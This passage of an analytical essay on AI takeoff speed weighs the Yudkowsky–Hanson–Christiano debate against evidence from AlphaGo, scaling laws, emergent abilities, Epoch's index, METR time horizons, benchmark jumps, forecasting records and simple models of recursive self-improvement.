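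The obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare when the possible profits are extreme, but he gives examples of good ideas that people overlooked for years, such as wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Nobody has proved it despite the promise of a million-dollar prize and lasting fame, though a short proof may exist.

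AlphaGo only partly supports this scenario. DeepMind gained a lot from the value network, which nobody else had published. But it also used far more hardware than its rivals, and it was working on a task that every Go programmer was trying to improve. Byrnes expects a breakthrough with very little hardware, and his main evidence is that the human brain works. By his own account, researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to discover how the brain's cortex learns. That problem may be hard, rather than neglected in the way that Go was.

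### How Go differs from other work

Any inference from AlphaGo to general AI has to allow for the ways in which Go suits a learning program.

| Feature | Go | Much professional work |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Exact and complete | Partly unwritten, and they can change |
| Score | A clear win or loss | Often disputed or known only years later |
| Practice | Millions of simulated games | Slow and expensive trials |
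| Range | One skill | Many skills in unfamiliar combinations |

Because the rules of Go are exact, AlphaGo could look many moves ahead without misjudging what each move would do. A manager who considers cutting prices cannot calculate the response of customers and competitors in the same way. Hidden information is another difficulty. Both players in Go see the whole board, so it is usually right to assume that the opponent will find the best reply. Zvi doubted that the same training would work as well in poker, where players cannot see each other's cards and a program that practises only against itself might leave weaknesses that others could exploit.

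Self-play requires a clear score because a program can't learn from a game without knowing who won. A program can't determine which of two business plans is better by checking them against a rulebook. Practice at tasks like this would also take far longer. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had taken a day, as many laboratory experiments do, playing them one after another would have taken more than 13,000 years.

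These differences are matters of degree, and parts of mathematics and programming are quite similar to Go. Hassabis describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning and search methods. Together with a second program, AlphaGeometry 2, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof proves statements in a formal language, so a computer can check every step. AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind program, searches for better algorithms and found a new method for multiplying matrices that is also easy to check.

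Hassabis thinks AlphaGo's search and planning techniques, combined with his company's Gemini models and specialised tools, will be critical for general AI. He also sets a standard that AlphaGo did not meet, which is to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. Nobody has an automatic way to score a game's depth and elegance. The successes he lists are good evidence that AlphaGo's methods work beyond board games, but the strongest cases come from fields where a machine can check whether an answer is right.

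AI research may partly resemble Go, because researchers can score a new model automatically, though large experiments use a great deal of computing power. In 2021 Christiano granted that progress would be extremely fast if AI's ability to improve AI grew the way AlphaZero's playing strength had, but he did not expect it to grow that way.

### What could tell the readings apart

| Reading of AlphaGo | What it suggests about general AI | What would count against it |
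|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A simple design could carry one project far ahead in a short time | Broad systems need many separate parts, or competitors stay close |
| Hanson | Many teams contribute, and no single tool is enough | One simple method masters most kinds of work |
| Christiano | Jumps become smaller as investment grows | A large jump in the area with the most spending |
| Byrnes | A different method overtakes language models with little hardware | Language models reach general AI first |

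AlphaGo doesn't settle which of these expectations is right, because a jump in Go is compatible with all of them. Hanson expects occasional large advances in narrow products, and Christiano expects them in neglected fields. Yudkowsky bet against the result, so his own view had not made it seem likely either. The result can still support his view over Hanson's if Hanson's made it seem even less likely. Suppose such a jump had a 10% chance under Yudkowsky's view and a 5% chance under Hanson's. Someone who had considered Hanson's view four times as likely as Yudkowsky's should now consider it only twice as likely. If the jump also had a 10% chance under Christiano's view, AlphaGo is not evidence for his view over Yudkowsky's, or the reverse.

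Evidence from systems broader than AlphaGo would be more useful. In 2016 Hanson asked for a dataset of software projects that recorded how general each innovation was, how much it improved performance and how large a team produced it. If small teams regularly made large and very general gains with some kind of AI software, a sudden local takeoff would become more plausible. A reader of his 2017 reply proposed watching whether AI systems keep becoming more capable without becoming more complicated.

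Language models have begun to provide such evidence. In about 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented under Yudkowsky's essay that much of its argument also fitted OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. A simple, standard design with a lot of computing power had beaten many specialised programs, and a larger version was substantially better a year later. He was less sure that one project had pulled far ahead, but a year after his comment he estimated that GPT-3 had been one or two years ahead of everyone else.

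Unlike AlphaGo Zero, these models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review of the two men's predictions, counts this as evidence for Hanson's view that accumulated knowledge is important. The review also says that programs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 needed human data. That is true of DeepMind's StarCraft program, which first learned from human games, but OpenAI's Dota 2 program learned through self-play. According to the review, the original predictions were too vague for either man to claim victory on whether human knowledge matters more than the right design. The review says with more confidence that Hanson was right about sharing. Yudkowsky had expected AI projects to have trouble using one another's improvements, but most of the field settled on the same kind of neural network, and improvements to it now help almost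 everyone.

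## Language models as a test of gradual progress

Language models can provide evidence that AlphaGo can't. A single model can write software, prove theorems and answer legal questions, so its progress spans many skills. Several rich companies compete to build the best one, together spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Christiano would expect a field like this to improve steadily. Forecasters have also recorded enough dated predictions to check whether steady improvement kept them from being surprised.

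### Scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a piece of text. Developers measure its error, called the loss, as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 14%.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and found that the loss followed a power law:

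L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α, with α ≈ 0.05

C is the computing power used in training, and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Some of the trends stayed smooth over a range of more than a factor of ten million.

A smooth law can still give bad advice about how to spend money. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra computing power into larger networks. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of weights, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

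L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.99. Its Chinchilla model had only 70 billion weights but learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.94. The two took similar amounts of computing power to train, and Chinchilla did better on most tests.

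A small fall in loss can require a large increase in computing power. In a November 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky complained that the percentage fall in loss was almost no guide to how far GPT-3 was ahead of GPT-2. He wanted to know how much more data or computing power GPT-2 would have needed to catch up. Kaplan's formula gives a rough answer. With α at 0.05, lowering the loss by 5% takes nearly three times as much computing power, and lowering it by 20% takes almost 90 times as much.

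Laboratories can use such curves to forecast their own models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 says the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The forecast covered how well GPT-4 would predict text, not which exams it would pass.

### How a smooth error rate produces abrupt scores

LeCun's formula for accumulating errors, which assumes that mistakes are independent and that any one of them causes failure, also shows how steady improvement can have sudden effects. If each step is correct with probability p, the chance of getting all n steps right is p^n.

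| Accuracy per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

An engineer who tracks single steps sees the error rate fall from 20% to 5% to 1%. A customer who only looks at finished ten-step tasks sees the program go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding. Someone with 100-step tasks notices almost nothing at first and sees the same sudden change later.

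The longest task that the model completes half the time has ln 0.5 / ln p steps, where p is its accuracy on each step. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Once errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can manage, so small improvements in accuracy per step can matter a great deal.

Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models the plan and the facts for a long task, so that the test measured only execution, and found that larger models could execute many more steps. But the steps weren't independent. A model with its own earlier mistakes in its context became more likely to make new ones, and increasing model size alone didn't fix this. Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided the problem. The formula p^n therefore overestimates the success of a model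 that compounds its errors and underestimates that of a model that corrects them.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected cases in which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In arithmetic, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no sums right, and accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion weights, although the loss had fallen smoothly as the models grew.

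In a reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo found that over 92% of the apparent cases in a large collection of tests came from two ways of scoring. One gave credit only if the whole answer matched exactly, and the other only if the model ranked the right option first. When they scored GPT-3's sums by how many digits were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. Using enough test questions also revealed that even the small models got a few whole sums right. The researchers could also produce "emergence" in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

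This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to someone who needs the correct answer, so the harsh score is often the one that matters in practice. To use the smooth score, a forecaster would have had to choose it in advance and know how many digits the model had to get right. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that some abilities improve sharply once the loss drops below a certain level, even on smoother scores.

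Two studies from 2025 complicate the dispute over whether jumps in ability are real or illusory. Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, the runs split into those that had learned the skill and those that hadn't, and the chance of learning it rose gradually with model size. A company that trains only one model of each size would see a jump, even though that chance had changed smoothly. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho tested how well scaling laws predict scores on particular tasks and found a close fit in only 39% of cases. A smoothly falling loss is good evidence that the next model will be better at some tasks, but weak evidence about which ones.

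### Epoch's index

One way round the quirks of single tests is to combine them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, places models on a single scale using many benchmarks. The statistical model behind it resembles the Elo formula. A model with capability C_m has an expected score on benchmark b of

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C_m − D_b)))

where D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and k is how sharply its scores rise with capability. Epoch sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150.

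The record on this index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the record has since risen in a nearly straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other language models.

The scores behind that line include a jump. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year after March 2023, and by June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet had raised it by only four points. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, then reached 142.7 in December 2024, almost 13 points higher within six months. That equals about two years of progress at 6 points a year, or four years at the slower rate between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The four-year figure is uncertain, because Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130. Still, this was a real break from the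 trend, and it happened in a crowded and well-funded field, where Christiano least expected one.

The o1 advance was also small by the standards of AlphaGo or of AI Impacts' history of technology, and competitors copied it quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model in January 2025 that scored higher than o1's September preview. Since o1, no record has beaten the previous one by much more than 3 points, or about three months of progress at the new rate. The index rose from 150 when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 to 166 after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 15 points a year.

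METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since found signs of a second acceleration at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On Anthropic's own version of the index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks most of the current speedup probably comes from using AI in research.

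There are several reasons to be careful with this figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analytical choices.

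Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Epoch's scores partly support him. Anthropic's best model was three points below the record in September 2025 and held the record the following June. By a crude calculation from the same scores, Anthropic improved by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by 18 or 19 points a year, about 1.4 times as fast, over the next eleven months.

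Outsiders also can't see all the data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says the public models alone could suggest a single step up in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. He thinks Anthropic's internal models rule out that reading. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. If the acceleration is real, Anthropic's staff knew about it months before anyone could find it in the public record.

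### METR's time horizons

METR also publishes the best-known graph of AI progress. To make it, METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and fits a curve of each model's success rate against the time the tasks take people. A model's time horizon is the task time at which its curve crosses 50%. The values below come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the doubling times are calculated from them.

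| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3½ months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

METR's fit in January 2026 gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with more than six months over the whole series since 2019. But the estimates become less certain as tasks get longer, which made it hard to tell whether progress had sped up in the most recent months. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time since GPT-5 could be anywhere from less than six weeks to eight months. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos at "at least" 16 hours and said its tasks could not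 reliably measure anything longer.

Epoch's index provides a rough substitute. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. At 14 or 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, which suggests that it did not accelerate separately from the index in 2026.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. If mistakes were equally likely in every minute of work, the 80% horizon would be about an hour and a half, a third of the 50% one. The much lower actual figure suggests that Opus 4.5 failed on a fair number of quite short tasks while succeeding on some long ones. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic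 over AI progress*, objects that a 50% standard is a poor measure of reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these systems. He adds that the graph covers software and not intelligence in general.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticizes the measurements themselves. Every task can be scored automatically, few tasks have a penalty for a wrong move, and none involves working with anyone else. METR acknowledges all of this. Witkin also thinks the group that supplied the human completion times was too small and unrepresentative. These faults affect the level of the curve more than its slope, since METR gave old and new models the same kind of task, but forecasting when AI will do a job requires knowing the level too.

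The best evidence about the level comes from data that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 on how often AI succeeded at tasks their own staff gave it. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates based on METR's graph and Epoch's index were 33 and 41 times as long. He acknowledges that an expert who knows the work may finish a task ten times as fast as the programmers whose times METR uses. If that accounts for a factor of ten, real work is still three or four times as hard for AI as the benchmark implies. OpenAI's figure is uncertain because he had to adjust it for vague or impossible requests, but no plausible adjustment removes a gap this large.

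### Single benchmarks

While the index climbed steadily, several individual tests went from nearly impossible to nearly solved.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 |
| RoboDojo | 27.6%, September 2026 | 64.9%, November 2026 |

FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of unpublished mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level, meant to resemble research. The first score comes from 50 original problems and the second from a corrected set of 43, because Epoch found errors in 42% of the whole collection. The correction can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty and the early models had solved only sound ones, they would have scored about 9% on the sound problems.

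Epoch's formula shows how such a change can occur while the index rises steadily. The odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose about 770-fold in those 14 months, while the record on the index rose by about 18 points. Each point therefore multiplied the odds by a little over 1.4, and about 18 points were enough to take a score from 5% to 98% without any break in the underlying trend.

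ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, all of which people can solve. Its publisher, the ARC Prize Foundation, divides the number of moves a person needs by the number a program needs and squares the result. A program that needs ten times as many moves as a person scores 1% on a level, one that needs twice as many scores 25%, and one that needs a quarter more scores 64%. The squaring exaggerates the last stretch of improvement. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30% in July, so the odds implied by the scores roughly tripled each month, both from March to July and from July to September. Three points on a scale chosen afterwards don't prove a trend, however regular they look, and nobody could have predicted this one in March from a single score of 0.50%.

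The September figure, from GPT-6 Astra, also depends on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers while it plays. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. Someone who read only the second figure would have had a very different impression of how far AI had come since spring.

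Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports a newer result, in which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for Astra. Anthropic says it never explicitly trained the model on some of the tasks where it improved. On a software benchmark, Fable 5.2 gained only 14 points over its predecessor and beat Astra by 4. These are the company's own figures, and companies tend to publicise their largest gains.

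Other tasks have lagged. Epoch AI introduced *EBR-bench* in July 2026, using a complicated board game to test whether AI improves with practice, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that AI struggles to learn from experience. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Even where AI does well, a single overall score can obscure differences between subjects. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points for mathematics but 164 for software, where Fable 5.1 had 167.

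An average over many tests can rise smoothly even when gains on individual tasks are sudden, because those gains come at different times. People affected by a particular task, such as mathematicians or robot manufacturers, can still experience sudden change.

### What the forecasting panels expected

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with superforecasters and specialists, including AI experts. It asked them to predict scores on three AI benchmarks and when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. When the institute checked the answers in 2025, it found that the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the AI experts 24.6%. The superforecasters had given a gold medal by 2025 a probability of 2.3%, and the AI experts 8.6%.

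The four questions all concerned AI over the same few years, so the errors on them weren't independent. Still, both groups missed in the same direction on all four, and the people with the best general forecasting records did worse than the specialists.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In spring 2026, assuming that general AI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But the results on real office work are a reason not to bring forward the date for all occupations by as much as the benchmarks alone would suggest.

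### The Olympiad predictions

Christiano and Yudkowsky made few conflicting predictions, but one was about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The terms appear on the page for a public betting market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at an Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

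To avoid arguments, Christiano defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, or problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Yudkowsky gave more than a 16% chance to AI having the ability by the end of 2025, and mentioned a set of past problems as a possible test. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that he preferred to settle the matter by whether an AI could win gold, because Yudkowsky's wording was less precise.

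In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which is silver-medal level and one point short of gold. They solved problem 6, which only five human contestants had solved completely. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule, and the programs failed to solve it. They also took up to three days on some problems, while human contestants get nine hours for all six.

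A year later, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits, just enough for gold. Neither solved problem 6, the hardest under the rule. Yudkowsky therefore won on the medal, and Christiano's 4% prediction held. The two men had agreed that a gold medal would count as one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky, doubling his weight relative to Christiano's, because Yudkowsky's 16% was twice Christiano's 8%. Had no AI won gold, Christiano's weight would have risen by only a tenth. Yudkowsky had also thought a gold medal unlikely, so the result shows only that he was less wrong than Christiano.

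Luck may have contributed to the gold medals. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses the American team coach's difficulty ratings, which run from 5 (easiest) to 50 (hardest). The five problems that the models solved were rated 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had included so many problems rated 25 or below. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, so the article treats the gold medals mainly as an advance in reliability. If one of the five solved problems had been harder, both companies might have won only silver, and Christiano would have looked right.

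This counts against the claim that gradual progress prevents surprise. Christiano expected smooth progress, and according to Epoch the advance that won the medal was small. He was still surprised, because he had misjudged how fast AI was improving at mathematics and how close it was to the medal threshold.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made the opposite error. In it, AI automates programming early in 2027 and far exceeds human ability by the end of that year. The scenario predicted, for example, that by mid-2025 AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, but the best models scored about 75% that August.

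In February 2026 the project graded its predictions for 2025. Progress on numerical measures had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted speed, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. At that pace, an event the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three years. Flaws in the SWE-bench test may explain part of the shortfall on that measure. OpenAI later examined 138 of its problems and found that at least 59% of them, or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

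The gap looks much larger on real work. Naam estimates that the original scenario overstates the length of task AI can handle with 80% success inside the companies by a factor of more than 100. He also finds that this length grew far more slowly at OpenAI between June and October 2026 than the scenario predicted, so the gap was widening. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had warned that benchmark tasks might differ a lot from real ones, and have since updated their forecasts.

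However, thezvi thinks the roughly twofold acceleration of AI research that METR found at Anthropic came several months earlier than the scenario predicted. If he is right, the scenario predicted AI's progress on ordinary work too early and its help with AI research too late.

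## How gradual progress could still end in a sudden change

If AI is already speeding up AI research, past trends may be a poor guide to the next few years. Each new model could be a modest step beyond the last, but with less and less time between models, until a year's worth of progress takes only weeks. Steady progress can also surprise outsiders if a company finishes a system months before telling anyone.

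### When each doubling is quicker than the last

Suppose an AI's ability doubles in four months, and every later doubling takes m times as long as the one before. If m is not 1, the time for n doublings is

4 × (1 − m^n) / (1 − m) months

| Total improvement | m = 0.7 | m = 1.0 | m = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 8-fold | 8.8 months | 12 months | 14.6 months |
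| 32-fold | 11.1 months | 20 months | 29.8 months |
| About 1,000-fold | 13.0 months | 40 months | 104 months |
| About 1,000,000-fold | 13.3 months | 80 months | 747 months |

Suppose an AI's ability first doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes m times as long as the one before. If m is 1.0, growth is exponential, with a doubling every four months. If m is 1.2, ability keeps rising, but a millionfold improvement takes 62 years. If m is 0.7, the AI completes six doublings in the first year and four more in the following month. Even an endless series of doublings would take only 4/(1 − 0.7), or about 13 months, in total. Nothing can double for ever, so a shortage of chips or some other limit would stop the process before then, and the consequences depend heavily on how capable the AI is by that point.

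The first two columns are hard to tell apart at the start. After eight months, the accelerating AI is only about one and a half times as capable as the steady one. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon.

A single, permanent speedup can also look like an explosion for a while. If the doubling time falls from four months to two and stays there, ability doubles six times in the first year, about as often as when m is 0.7. In the thirteenth month, ability grows by about 40% after the single speedup, compared with about fifteenfold when m is 0.7.

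Progress can accelerate without feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether straight lines or curves that steepen towards a fixed date better predicted later data. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which people had developed.

### What sets the multiple

Every doubling requires twice as much absolute improvement as the one before. If the pace of improvement also doubles, the next doubling takes exactly as long as the last. In general,

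m = 2 / (factor by which the pace rises with each doubling)

Research must therefore go 2.9 times as fast after each doubling for a multiple of 0.7, but only 1.7 times as fast for a multiple of 1.2.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the same condition in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Their measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. If E is the elasticity of the pace of improvement with respect to efficiency, then m = 2^(1 − E). Progress speeds up by itself if E is greater than 1, even if the company never adds another researcher or chip. E has two parts:

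E = effect of past discoveries on new ones + (effect of AI's ability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI's ability)

The first part reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Studies of industries from farming to semiconductors estimate it at well below 1, so those industries needed ever more research to keep growing at the same rate. AI has to make up the difference through the second part, but several things can weaken its effect.

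One way gradual progress could end in a sudden change is that research could speed up sharply once little of the work still needs people. Suppose AI instantly completes a share f of all research work, and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is twice as fast when AI does half the work, four times at 75%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. If the automated share rose steadily, research would therefore speed up only a little for years before speeding up enormously, unless the last few tasks are much harder to automate than the rest.

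Experiments also need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its products and the rest for experiments and other training runs. A million automated researchers could run out of chips to test their ideas on. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can substitute for extra computing power in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

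Data could be a limit too. Developers can generate endless practice problems in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that AI will probably need new methods to learn from fewer examples before it can improve as quickly in other fields. Without such methods, an AI that is excellent at improving its own software might remain mediocre at most other work.

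AI may also help with only one part of the problem. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total cost falls only to 55% of what it was, and eliminating that process would cut the total by half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until it is limited by the part AI hasn't improved.

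Finally, it takes time to turn a discovery into a finished model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number similar to the one that epidemiologists use for diseases:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's ability could speed up research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing and development, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next generation. But a gain can multiply by at most R in each development cycle, however many researchers a company has. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, a gain can double at most twice a year. This is a good reason to doubt that AI could go from human level to far beyond it in days, though AI might also shorten the cycle.

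Burtsev shows that R can pass 1 without any visible change, because gains grow very slowly at first. Companies can also pass the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose each of two equal companies has an R of 0.7 from its own work, and improvements copied from the other add 0.4, for a combined R of 1.1. Hanson hoped that leaks between competitors would stop one project from getting far ahead. In this model they might, but they could also push the whole industry into accelerating growth.

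In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson combined many of these forces in one model. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of human work, by economic value, to being able to do all of it. It would then take a year or less to far surpass people. He guessed that investors would not fully notice AI until about 2034, which already looks much too late. By 2025, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson was suggesting that AI could improve a thousandfold in a year. That is ten doublings, slightly faster than the 0.7 column in the table. The same article cites interviews in which AI researchers expected automation to speed up progress by a factor of 2 to 20.

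### Whether the easy improvements will run out

Some people expect m to rise above 1 before AI reaches human level. Companies already employ thousands of people to improve AI, who will make the easy discoveries first. By the time an AI can match them, the remaining improvements may be too hard for anyone of that ability. The first human-level AI would then be no better at redesigning itself than the first humans were.

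This argument requires researchers to run out of ideas for improving AI just as it reaches the level of a skilled researcher. In chess, programmers did not run out of ideas when their programs reached human level. Programs continued to gain about 50 Elo points a year after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, even though their programmers played far worse chess than the programs did. Hassabis points out that AlphaZero still found interesting new strategies twenty years after Deep Blue's win, although players had been using computers to analyse chess for years. Chess is good evidence that progress need not stop at human level, but it is no evidence that progress would accelerate there, because chess programs don't write better chess programs.

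An AI would also start with an advantage over early humans, because it could read everything people have published about mathematics and computing, including the latest papers on AI. People needed thousands of years to develop the idea of a logic gate.

The first human-level AI might also work much faster than a person. Suppose a company trains an AI for two years on the equivalent of 20 years of human experience. If learning and working take similar amounts of computation, the same computer can then run the AI at ten times human speed. People who expect a slower takeoff reply that the first human-level AI may need a whole supercomputer just to think at human speed, and would get faster only as chips improve. But today's language models already write faster than people, so that seems less likely than it once did.

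AI research provides more direct evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 review of the debate, describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last. The review also quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI research to follow the same course as mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but by autumn 2026 OpenAI was claiming that an AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Patel thinks AI research contains many easy discoveries that people have lacked the patience to make. He and the economists could both be right, since discoveries can get harder while AI makes the search for them much cheaper.

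### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic. In September 2026 the company said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. It had not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. thezvi reports that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times that month. The figures are compatible because, although doing 26% of the work instantly would make research only 1.35 times as fast by the formula above, Claude also helps with the rest.

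Staff surveys give much higher numbers. In April, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, but such answers are hard to interpret. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, which had also relied on a staff survey. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the level of risk, partly because it was small and because people find it hard to judge their own productivity. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

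Cunningham and colleagues used the April survey to check whether progress was accelerating by itself. They first calculated how much AI would have to raise research productivity for this to happen. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1. They then estimated from public models that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on Epoch's index. Progress would therefore accelerate by itself if each extra point made research at least about 15% more productive.

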